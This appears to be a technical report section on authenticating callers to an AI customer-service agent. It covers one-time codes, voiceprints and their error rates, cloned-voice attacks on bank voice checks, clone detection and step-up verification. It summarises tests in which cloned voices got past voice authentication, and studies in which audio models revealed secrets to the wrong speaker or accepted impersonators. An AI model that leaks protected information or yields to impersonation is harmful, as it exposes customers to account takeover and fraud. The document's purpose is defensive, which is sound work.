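Asking for codes also exposes customers to fraud outside the call. Each time an agent asks Maria to read out a code, she gets more used to giving codes to an automated voice that says it represents her electricity company. An impostor's call can sound exactly the same. Fintech News Philippines' *Why the End of SMS OTPs Is Only the Start* describes fraudsters who imitate "the familiar rituals of bank verification" to get customers to hand over access. The size of this effect is unknown, but a company that tells customers never to share a code undermines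 that warning when its agent asks for one.

The company could promise to ask for codes only when the customer has placed the call. She would then know not to give a code to anyone who calls her, but the promise wouldn't protect her if she called a fraudulent support number she had found online. The company can also state the code's purpose in the message that contains it. "Use this code to approve a change of phone number" gives her a better chance of noticing a scam than the code alone.

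It is safer to reverse the direction, which NIST also allows. The agent reads out a number, and Maria types it into the company's app, where she has already signed in. The model doesn't receive a secret from her, and she doesn't get used to reading codes aloud. This isn't phishing-resistant either, since an impostor could persuade her to type in a number from someone else's call. But before she enters it, the app can show her what she is about to approve, such as a refund or a new phone number.

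## Voice recognition as proof of identity

In speaker verification, the company compares the sound of Maria Jensen's voice with a sample it stored earlier. On a phone call she is already speaking, and unlike a one-time code, the check doesn't require her to have a registered phone or read out a number.

### From speech to a decision

A voice check has five steps:

1. At enrollment, Maria speaks for a while, and a neural network converts the recording into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The company stores this vector, often called a voiceprint.
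2. When someone later calls and claims to be Maria, the same network converts the caller's speech into a second vector.
3. Software calculates a score for how similar the two vectors are.
4. The verifier compares the score with a threshold that the company has set in advance.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the verifier accepts the caller. Otherwise the caller has to try again or use another method.

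During training, the network learns to produce similar vectors for recordings of the same person and different vectors for recordings of different people. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) trained one network on YouTube recordings of 111,284 speakers. Another of their networks represents each voice with 256 numbers.

A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If e is the vector from enrollment and t is the vector from the new call, the score is

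s(e, t) = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖) = Σ eᵢtᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ tᵢ²).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. For example, with vectors of only two numbers, an enrollment vector of (3, 4) and a call vector of (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A call vector of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the same enrollment vector. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept the first caller and reject the second.

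Some companies ask the caller to say a fixed passphrase. The verifier can then check the words as well as the voice, and the caller makes the same sounds as in the enrollment recording, which makes the two easier to compare. Passive checking works on whatever the caller says while explaining the problem. It takes no extra time and can continue through the call, so it might detect a different person taking over. But the agent shouldn't open the account until the caller has said enough for the check to work.

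### Two kinds of error

Maria's score varies from call to call with her phone, the background noise and how she is speaking. Strangers' scores vary too, and some strangers sound like her. The system will therefore make some mistakes wherever the company sets the threshold. The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Temoshok and colleagues note that organizations usually favor a low false match rate, because a rejected customer can try again or authenticate some other way.

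The NIST guideline requires the biometrics it permits to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The table applies those two figures to a million calls, 1,000 of them from impostors.

| Callers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 impostors | 0.1 | 999.9 |
| 999,000 account holders | 949,050 | 49,950 |

On average, one impostor would get in for every ten million calls. The errors would mostly affect account holders, 49,950 of whom would be wrongly rejected. If each of them then contacted a human agent, the company would pay about $390,000, based on Deloitte's average of $7.80 per contact. About 98% of rejected callers would be genuine, so a rejection, like a wrong answer to a security question, is only weak evidence of fraud.

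The 1 in 10,000 figure is for "zero-effort" impostors, who speak in their own voices and don't try to sound like Maria. It doesn't measure the risk from a skilled mimic or a cloned voice.

### Error rates over the phone

Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On recordings of celebrities taken from online videos, good systems now score below 1%. Phone calls are harder, partly because traditional phone lines carry a narrower range of frequencies.

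The best recent evidence comes from NIST's evaluations of speaker recognition, which it has run since 1996. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 11 teams. The audio came from phone calls and videos, in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. Barahona and colleagues tested each of their networks separately on this audio and got equal error rates between 6.5% and 14.4%. One network had an error rate of 0.76% on the celebrity recordings and 8.06% on the NIST audio.

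An equal error rate of 8% does not mean that a company has to accept 8% of impostors, since it can raise the threshold. To see what that would cost, suppose that the scores of genuine callers and impostors both follow bell curves of the same width. Then

FNMR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FMR) − 2Φ⁻¹(1 − EER)),

where FMR, FNMR and EER are the false match, false non-match and equal error rates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses an equal error rate of 8% and the same million calls.

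| False match rate | False non-match rate | Impostors accepted | Account holders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 80 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 31% | 10 | 314,000 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 1 | 610,000 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 0.1 | 817,000 |

At NIST's false match rate, such a system would turn away four out of five customers. Meeting both of NIST's figures would take an equal error rate of about 0.4%. These are rough estimates, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes. NIST also deliberately used difficult audio, with comparisons across languages and between phone and video sound, so a customer who enrolls and calls back on the same phone, in the same language, should be easier to recognize. Still, the gap is wide enough that a company should ask a vendor for error rates measured on phone calls like its own.

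### Language, accent, age and illness

Most of the evidence about particular groups of speakers comes from recordings other than phone calls. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, October 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems under eleven kinds of difficult conditions. On the two collections chosen for variety of accent or dialect, the average equal error rate was 24.8%, and the strongest systems had rates of 20% to 22%. Systems that did well on one collection often did less well on the other (a rank correlation of 0.55), so a good result for Chinese dialects is weak evidence about accents in English.

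Speaking a second language had no consistent effect on error rates in *FROST-EMA* (2025), a collection of Finnish and Russian speech. Women had a lower equal error rate in their second language (3.3%) than in their first (5.2%), while men had a higher one (4.3%, compared with 3.3%).

*Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used dedicated speaker-verification system, on pairs of recordings that were difficult in one particular way. In half the pairs, both recordings were of the same speaker, so guessing would score 50%.

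| Difficulty | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Language | 99.3% |
| Different recording devices | 94.7% |
| More than ten years between recordings of one speaker | 94.1% |
| Dialect | 93.0% |
| Recordings under two seconds | 78.8% |

The last row matters for passive checking because many answers to an agent's questions are that short. In Shangguan and colleagues' tests, increasing the speech from half a second to three seconds reduced the average equal error rate from 31% to 5% on one collection, but only from 36% to 16% on another.

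A company can reduce the effect of age by updating the voiceprint after successful calls, which NIST allows for the biometrics it permits. But one false match would then move Maria's voiceprint toward the impostor's voice and make the next false match more likely.

Illness seems to affect voice recognition less than one might expect. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* compared healthy adults to adults with speech disorders. The equal error rate was 3.1% for the healthy group, between 2.9% and 3.1% for two groups of patients, and 2.4% for people with voice disorders, who were significantly easier to recognize. But because the comparison is between different people, it doesn't show what happens when a customer enrolls in good health and then calls with laryngitis.

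Fear may be a bigger problem for a service line, since people call about stolen cards and emptied accounts. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on recordings of acted emotion. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when the enrollment recording was neutral and the later one fearful. Five of the models were not trained to recognize speakers, which probably inflates both figures, and Kamel and colleagues warn that they could not verify that all their comparisons were properly matched.

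The study also tested whether the audio compression used to transmit speech causes more errors for some age groups than others. For the models trained on speakers, the extra error averaged only about 0.3 percentage points, though individual tests varied much more. The results for accented speech under compression can't isolate the effect of accent, because the accented and reference speakers came from different collections. The effect of accent on real phone lines is still largely unmeasured.

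### Why NIST rules out voice

Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only as part of multi-factor authentication with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. Services must always offer a non-biometric alternative. Voice is prohibited: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The Kantara Initiative now offers to assess services' compliance with this volume, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

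The guideline doesn't separately explain its ban on voice, but it gives general reasons for limiting biometrics. The false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation, and a biometric comparison yields a probability, whereas a code is either right or wrong. Biometric characteristics also aren't secrets. Someone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, and a customer whose voiceprint leaks can't easily replace it, because few systems offer a way to revoke one.

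These reasons apply especially strongly to voice, though this is an inference. People give out samples of their voices in every call, voicemail greeting and online video. A phone line also fails another NIST requirement. A company that compares biometrics on its own systems must first authenticate the device that captures the sample, then receive the sample over a protected connection. An ordinary call allows neither, because the company can't tell whether the sound comes from a person at a microphone or from a computer. Removing the ban on voice would therefore not by itself make voice checks over the phone acceptable.

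### Voice as one signal among several

Private companies don't have to follow NIST, and vendors argue that voice is accurate enough to be useful. In *A closer look at a Vice.com account of a synthetic spoof*, ID R&D, which sells voice biometrics, claims a false match rate of about 1 in 50,000 with 5% to 10% of genuine attempts rejected. It calls this five times better than a four-digit PIN. The figure is for high-quality audio, such as a mobile app can capture, and ID R&D concedes that voice recognition has limitations over the phone. It also treats detecting recordings and synthetic speech as a separate part of security, with its own error rate.

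The better case for keeping voice recognition on a phone line is that a match is modest evidence of identity. At an equal error rate of 8%, a match multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. A system that met NIST's two figures would multiply them by 9,500. A phone-line match is therefore roughly as strong as a correct answer to a security question when one impostor in ten has a stolen record. A match should not by itself let anyone see an account.

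A mismatch is more useful. If one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, a mismatch raises the probability to about one in 88. The caller is still very probably Maria, but the company now has a reason to ask for stronger evidence before changing her phone number, and the check took no effort on her part. The check could also catch an impostor who has her bill and has obtained her one-time code but hasn't thought about her voice. It offers little protection against someone who has prepared for all three.

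The company can keep voice in this supporting role by recording the result of the voice check in the verified session state as a warning that tools may act on, but never as an authentication factor that gives access to them. NIST's rules treat other fraud signals in much the same way.

### Can a language model recognize a speaker?

All the systems described above are programs that only compare voices. A speech-to-speech agent, which receives the caller's voice directly, could in principle make the comparison itself, but tests so far suggest it would do so badly.

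*Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general audio models on pairs of celebrity recordings. Each model had to say whether both recordings came from the same speaker and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives equal error rates, where guessing would score 50%. Each hard pair contains either two recordings of men or two of women.

| System | Standard pairs | Hard pairs |
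|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN (dedicated) | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The dedicated system had an advantage because it was trained on similar recordings. The language models also used at most 16 of the 101 possible confidence values, which may have hidden some of the differences they could detect. But when GPT-4o named a speaker's gender, it was right 97% of the time, and its error rate rose sharply when gender could no longer help tell speakers apart. It seems to have relied on broad characteristics that Maria shares with millions of women.

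A newer model shows the same pattern. In *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026), models listened to a recording and chose which of two written descriptions fitted the speaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 97% of the time when the descriptions differed in gender and 92% when they differed in accent. When the wrong description was nearly correct, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Special training helps a great deal, but only under familiar conditions. *TS-SP* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) reduced the equal error rate of Qwen2.5-Omni from 32.0% to 4.4% on celebrity recordings. On a Chinese collection the rate was still 16.7%, and when asked for a plain yes or no, the model wrongly answered "yes" for 65% of pairs of recordings from different people. On the celebrity recordings, asking in Chinese instead of English raised the share of wrongly accepted pairs from 6% to 20%, although the equal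 error rate hardly changed. The change in wording had, in effect, moved the threshold for accepting a match. NIST requires biometric systems to use a fixed threshold, but a company could shift it without noticing by editing its agent's prompt.

Ren and colleagues trained another audio model, Kimi-Audio, which slightly outperformed the dedicated system on recordings under two seconds (80.9% against 78.8%) but did worse in every other condition they tested.

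*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested a task closer to what a service agent would have to do. A speaker told an assistant a secret and asked it not to tell anyone else. Later, either the same speaker or someone else asked about the secret. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro decided correctly whether to reveal it 76% of the time, and revealed about 23% of the secrets it should have withheld. Three open models did no better than chance. When the test used voices that resembled the original speaker's, the accuracy of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 66% to 61%.

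When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same conversations as text, with correct labels for who was speaking, it still revealed about 6% of the secrets it should have kept. Better speech and speaker recognition would therefore not be enough to prevent every leak.

Language models do much better when a dedicated network supplies the speaker vectors. Thebaud and colleagues reduced a small model's equal error rate to 1.9% on the standard pairs this way, though a larger model remained at 14.8% for reasons they couldn't explain. *Voices as Handles* (2026) reports 97% to 98% accuracy for a text model given such vectors. But the dedicated network has already done the difficult part, and a line of code can compare its score with a threshold more predictably than a language model can. Even *SpeakerLLM* (2026), which presents a language model built to compare speakers, recommends connecting the model to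 a calibrated scoring system when a decision depends on a threshold.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by voice because of privacy and surveillance risks, according to its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. This limit covers naming an unknown voice, but apparently not comparing two recordings. When Thebaud and colleagues had a later GPT-4o audio model compare pairs of recordings, it gave a usable answer for all but 0.05% of them. A company therefore can't count on refusals to stop its agent from judging whether a caller sounds like the customer. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models it released in July 2026, lists speaker identification among the risks testers examined but gives no score for it.

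### Consent to a voiceprint

Some laws restrict the collection of voiceprints. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company, before it collects a person's voiceprint, to tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and to get a written release. The act exempts financial institutions that are subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so it may cover a voice check at an electricity company but not the same check at a bank. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

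Passive checking makes consent easy to overlook because the customer doesn't have to do anything. A company could enroll Maria from old call recordings without her knowledge. Asking her first means little if refusing would cut her off from the service, which is another reason to offer a different method, as NIST requires.

Other people's voices are harder to handle. If Maria's son calls on her behalf, the verifier has to make a vector from his voice to find out that it isn't hers, even though he hasn't agreed to this. The company can announce the check at the start of the call and delete the vectors of callers who don't match, but then it can't use those vectors to recognize an impostor who calls again.

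## Cloned voices and their detection

The false match rate of a voice check covers only impostors who speak in their own voices. Some impostors use a cloned voice, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Speaker verification measures how closely a caller's voice resembles Maria Jensen's stored sample, and a clone of her voice is designed to resemble hers.

### Why a clone can pass

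A voice check works because few strangers sound much like the person they claim to be. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) compared the voices of 220 speakers using vectors like those in a voiceprint, and paired each speaker with the most similar other voice in the group. These pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6.

Cloning software imitates Maria's own voice, so an attacker doesn't need to find a stranger who sounds like her. The better the clone, the closer its score comes to hers. Raising the threshold then helps little, because a threshold that rejects a good clone will also reject Maria when she calls from a noisy street.

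The odds calculation from the earlier sections shows the damage. Let c be the share of impostors who use a clone and q the share of clones that pass. With FMR and FNMR as the false match and false non-match rates, a match multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by

(1 − FNMR) / ((1 − c) × FMR + c × q).

For a system that meets NIST's two figures, this factor is 9,500 when no impostor uses a cloned voice. If one impostor in ten uses a clone and 80% of clones pass, it falls to 12. If every impostor uses one, it falls to 1.2, and a match is almost no evidence of identity. These shares are illustrative, but once clones are common, the system's accuracy against impostors using their own voices hardly matters.

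In a 2017 test, BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled in HSBC's voice check, and his non-identical twin got into the account over the phone by imitating him without any software, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. HSBC called the voice check very secure but said it would review ways to make it more sensitive.

### Tests by journalists and researchers

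In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), Joseph Cox describes using a synthetic copy of his voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account that February. ID R&D responded to this test by defending the accuracy of voice biometrics. In March 2023, a Guardian journalist did the same as Cox at Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits in Australia. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*, Centrelink's check also required a customer reference number.

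In 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl tested two more British banks. *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* reports that a clone of her voice passed the checks at Santander and Halifax, and that it worked from her kitchen table as well as from the office. She called from her registered phone number, which Santander's system recognized before it asked for her voice, so her test defeated the voice check but not the check on the phone. She notes that a criminal would have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. She did not try to move money, but she points out that the information available at that stage would help a criminal, since scammers win people's trust by knowing their recent transactions.

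Both banks defended the method. Santander said it had seen no fraud from voice ID, and Halifax called voice ID optional. Each said it was more secure than knowledge-based authentication and only one of several layers of protection. The comparison with security questions may be correct, but those questions are weak protection. Santander's report of no fraud is only moderately reassuring, because a cloned voice that passes looks like an ordinary successful match in the bank's logs. The bank would learn of the fraud mainly from customers who noticed something wrong.

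All these reporters used their own accounts and clones of their own voices. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, so the tests show that a clone can pass but not how often.

In a 2023 study, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner found a way to get synthetic speech past voice authentication, even in systems that also try to detect it. Against some of the weaker systems, they succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a call center service, they succeeded 10% of the time with a single four-second attempt and over 40% of the time in less than thirty seconds. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* summarizes the study.

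Limiting attempts works well for one-time codes but would not help much against cloned voices. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 27% of the time, compared with 3 in a million for three guesses at a six-digit code. Kassis still considers voice authentication better than no additional security, and Hengartner hopes that companies relying on voice alone will add stronger measures. Cloning and detection have both changed since 2023, so these are not current rates for any system on sale.

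### Who has dropped voice login

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the central bank's top financial regulator and the host of the discussion, replied that this might be something they could think about "partnering on", but she gave banks no new instructions.

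Altman's claim goes further than the Waterloo evidence, in which nine out of ten single attempts against Amazon's system failed, though clones have improved since. In April 2024, his company, OpenAI, had already urged businesses to phase out voice-based authentication ahead of the launch of its own cloning tool, which it was still holding back 16 months later, according to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*.

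The clearest withdrawals have come from suppliers. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026, as the end-of-support date for Voice ID, the Amazon service that the Waterloo researchers tested. Google removed all references to its Speaker ID from its website in July 2025.

Clones were only part of the reason the companies left. Matt Smallman, a consultant, told Mitchell that neither company's product had the fraud watchlists or synthetic speech detection that top banks needed. As synthetic speech became harder to detect, the growing risk to the companies' reputations made it easier for them to leave. Simon Marchand, another consultant, blames Amazon for investing too little, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Amazon recommended a company that also sells voice biometrics, so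 it was leaving the business without rejecting the method.

Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced voice biometrics for the company's call center software from September 15, 2026, covering calls handled by people and by AI voice agents. In 2025, Smallman had been 95% sure that Microsoft's older voice product would look very different or be gone within five years. Companies using the new feature can add one-time codes and security questions. Of these three methods, NIST accepts only the codes, and Microsoft no longer presents codes sent by text message as secure in Entra ID.

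The institutions in the journalists' tests have been slower to change, as far as the public record shows. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, an undated page, tells Centrelink callers how to enroll by repeating a phrase three times. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a decision on a customer's complaint, describes voice recognition as one way Halifax can verify its customers and treats the design of security systems as primarily a matter for the bank's commercial judgment.

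### Whether people can hear the difference

Staff may also miss a cloned voice that the software failed to detect. In a peer-reviewed study of 604 listeners, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to one group of 304 and asked whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two real people with similar voices, so the listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

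The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. Two more studies tested the same judgment. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), also peer-reviewed, tested 50 listeners per experiment. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments through an online game, using synthetic speech from 138 systems.

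| Study | Listeners | Synthetic voices judged correctly | Real voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

In both of Lavan and colleagues' experiments, listeners called clones human almost as often as they called real people human. The researchers had removed breaths and obvious flaws from all the recordings, which probably made the task harder. Listeners did better in Barrington and colleagues' study, but their judgments were still very weak evidence. They called 67.4% of real voices and 39.2% of clones real, so a judgment of "real" multiplies the odds that a voice is real by about 1.7.

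Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on synthetic speech had barely changed, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. Lavan and colleagues' work suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. Their listeners called the same 40 real voices human 81% of the time when the other voices were less convincing, and 62% of the time when the other voices were clones. The newer game contained more modern synthetic voices, which may have made players doubt real speech in the game without their having become more suspicious in daily life.

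In a smaller experiment, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech.

Most such studies use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out. Staff on a service call hear more speech, which probably helps them detect fake voices, since longer clips improved accuracy in Barrington and colleagues' study. But staff have not been told to expect half the voices to be fake, and they are trying to solve the caller's problem at the same time, which probably makes detection harder.

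### How detectors work

Unlike speaker verification, a clone detector needs no sample of Maria's voice, because it estimates only whether a person or a computer produced the speech. Early synthetic voices had audible flaws, such as unnatural rhythm, a robotic tone and breaks between sounds, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Modern detectors are neural networks that learn to find subtler traces of synthesis by training on large numbers of real and synthetic recordings. As with speaker verification, the company sets a threshold for the detector's score. A caller has to pass both checks, so a genuine customer whom either check rejects needs another way to authenticate.

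Researchers often compare detectors through ASVspoof, a series of public evaluations. The organizers give all teams labeled recordings for training, then test their detectors on other recordings, including speech from generators absent from the training set. A common measure is again the equal error rate, but here the two errors are missing a synthetic clip and flagging a real one. Some rounds also measure the detector and the speaker verifier together, because a synthetic voice that fools the detector does no harm if it doesn't resemble the customer's.

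Müller and Choong ran a detector alongside their human players, and it gave the right answer for 94.5% of clips. Its accuracy was above 99% on four of the ten families of generators, but fell to 83.7% on generators built like language models and 84.7% on those that use diffusion, a method that gradually turns noise into speech. Müller and Choong write in their summary that the detector maintained "over 94.5% accuracy across all conditions", but these two lower figures contradict that. Müller works for a company that sells synthetic voices.

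Human listeners and the detector had partly different weaknesses. Listeners did worst on commercial generators, where they were right 61.3% of the time and the detector was right more than 90% of the time. Both had trouble with generators built like language models. A human second opinion might therefore help with some clones, but not all.

Even the lower detector figures may be optimistic for a company's phone line. The detector's training data and the test clips both came partly from public collections, so the training data may have included clips from some of the same generators. Müller and Choong warn that detectors generalize poorly to unfamiliar generators. Good results on ASVspoof 5 may not carry over to current clones either. Listeners in the game recognized 85.9% of its synthetic clips, a much higher share than of the commercial clips, which suggests that its fakes are easier to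 detect, at least by ear.

Phone calls could also cause a detector to miss more clones and flag more genuine customers. The line's narrow frequency range and compression remove detail, which may include the traces that a detector relies on. Compression also adds artificial traces to genuine speech, and background noise can hide the evidence. The ASVspoof organizers added phone transmission to their tests in 2021 for this reason, but Müller and Choong's figures don't come from phone calls. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates, measured on calls like its own and against generators that the vendor did not use in training.

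Most accuracy figures describe a detector's performance on synthetic speech whose makers were not trying to fool it. In the Waterloo study, Kassis and Hengartner tried to fool the checks they faced, and those checks did much less well. A company can update its detector to handle new generators, but usually only after they appear.

### False alarms when clones are rare

Suppose that impostors make 1,000 of a million calls, as in the earlier examples, and use a cloned voice in 100 of those 1,000. Suppose also that the detector is right 94.5% of the time on both real and synthetic speech.

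| Callers | Number | Flagged as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | 999,000 | 54,945 |
| Impostors using their own voices | 900 | 50 |
| Impostors using a cloned voice | 100 | 95 |

Only about one flag in 580 would be correct. In general, if π is the share of calls with a cloned voice, d the share of clones that the detector catches, and f the share of real voices that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

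πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half its flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real voice in 10,600, instead of one in 18. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how common clones are. During an attack in which one call in 100 used a clone, about one flag in seven would be correct with the same detector.

If each flagged account holder needed one contact with a human agent, at Deloitte's average of $7.80, the company would spend about $430,000, or roughly $4,500 for each clone caught. A bank might accept that, given the FBI's figure of roughly $51,000 lost per account-takeover complaint, but an electricity company that mainly protects bills probably would not.

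Either way, the money would be wasted if the human only listened to the caller again. At the rates Barrington and colleagues measured, a listener would miss about four clones in ten and suspect about a third of genuine customers. When a call is flagged, it would be better to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the voice, such as approval in the company's app. This would also be cheaper, and a false alarm would delay most customers by only a few seconds.

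### Cloned voices that deceive people

Cloned voices can also persuade people when no voiceprint system is involved. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request, and the chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers.

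Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities. According to Reuters' sources, they recovered roughly €53 million and about €36 million is still missing, though these figures don't quite add up to the total. Nobody used a voiceprint system, so a better one would not have helped. Calling the lawyer back on a number the bank already had would probably have exposed the fraud.

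The same kind of deception also works on a smaller scale. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. In testimony to the US Senate's committee on aging, Benda (2026) concluded that seeing or hearing someone "can no longer be treated as proof of identity".

It is unclear how much money people lose to cloned voices. India recorded about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints and losses of 225 billion rupees in 2025, but Seth notes that the government has no separate national figure for voice cloning. Such a figure would be hard to produce, since a victim often can't tell whether the caller used a clone, did an impression or just sounded plausible on a bad line. Companies that sell detectors face the same difficulty when they estimate losses, and they benefit from high estimates.

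### Agents that ignore the voice

A conversational agent that never uses voice as evidence of identity is not exposed to attacks on voiceprints, because it has no similarity score for a cloned voice to pass. In a cascade, the language model receives only a transcript, which is the same whether or not the caller sounds like Maria. A speech-to-speech model might be more lenient with a caller who sounds like her, even if its instructions forbid this. The company can keep that leniency from giving the caller access by having the tools check the verified session state, which a voice cannot change.

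The agent is also a poor target for the kind of deception that worked at Fideuram, because it has no chief executive or old acquaintance whose voice it has learned to trust. Callers can still mislead it with what they say. Zhang and Yang's simulated impersonators did so using only text, and a cloned voice would add little to this kind of deception.

Two indirect risks remain. The first is that someone with a convincing voice calls Maria, pretends to work for her electricity company and gets her to reveal a one-time code. Even an agent that doesn't use voices to authenticate people will accept the code if the impostor passes it on before it expires. Mitchell considers scams that use synthetic speech to deceive vulnerable customers the biggest threat deepfakes currently pose to customer safety. He writes that they affect knowledge-based credentials far more than biometrics.

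The second risk arises when the agent transfers a caller to an employee, who may find the voice persuasive even though the software ignored it. The company can reduce this risk by sending the verified session state with the call, so the employee sees that the caller has not yet authenticated, and by enforcing the same limits in the employee's tools.

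## Step-up verification and account recovery

With step-up verification, a company's agent asks for stronger evidence of identity only when a request carries more risk. People often ask for several things in one conversation, some far riskier than others. Demanding strong evidence at the start will turn away customers who only want to know when the office opens, but an impostor will be able to move money if the agent accepts weak evidence throughout.

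### One conversation, four requests

Suppose Maria Jensen opens the chat window on her electricity company's website without signing in. She asks about opening hours and then about a thermostat she ordered. Next she wants to change her mailing address, and finally she wants the company to pay the money from August's double charge into her bank account. The company might set these requirements:

| Request | Evidence required | What checks it | What the agent may say meanwhile |
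|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | None | Nothing | The hours |
| Order status | Order number and postal code | The order tool, which returns only a delivery date | That it is looking for the order |
| Change of address | Approval in the company's app, where she has already signed in | The login service, then the address tool | That a request will appear in the app if her details match a customer who uses it |
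| Payout to a bank account | A passkey login within the last five minutes | The login service, then the payment tool | That every payout to a bank account needs a new login |

The order number and postal code are weak evidence of identity, since both may appear on the parcel. They are enough here only because the tool reveals so little. If the delivery date counts as personal information, a US federal agency would probably need AAL2 even for this.

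A customer's new address may later receive bills, refund checks and codes for recovering the account, so the company should judge the risk of a change of address by what it makes possible afterward. Temoshok and colleagues recommend letting customers update the addresses that receive security notices once they have authenticated at AAL2, or at AAL1 if their account supports nothing stronger.

The payout's destination matters as much as its amount. If the company returns the money to the card Maria paid with, an impostor gains little, so the company could reasonably ask for less evidence. Sending it to a bank account named during the chat is much riskier.

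While a check is pending, the agent should not confirm anything that the check protects. Saying "I've sent a request to your app" would reveal that the account exists and that its owner uses the app, so the table has a more guarded version. The agent also shouldn't read out the old address or say whether the company owes a refund. It can still answer general questions while Maria looks for her phone.

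### When another check is worth its cost

An extra check prevents some fraud but also stops some genuine customers. Let p be the probability that the claimant is an impostor, d the share of impostors that the check would stop, and L the loss if one gets through. Let f be the share of genuine customers who would fail the check, and C the cost of each such failure. The check is worth its cost if

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × C.

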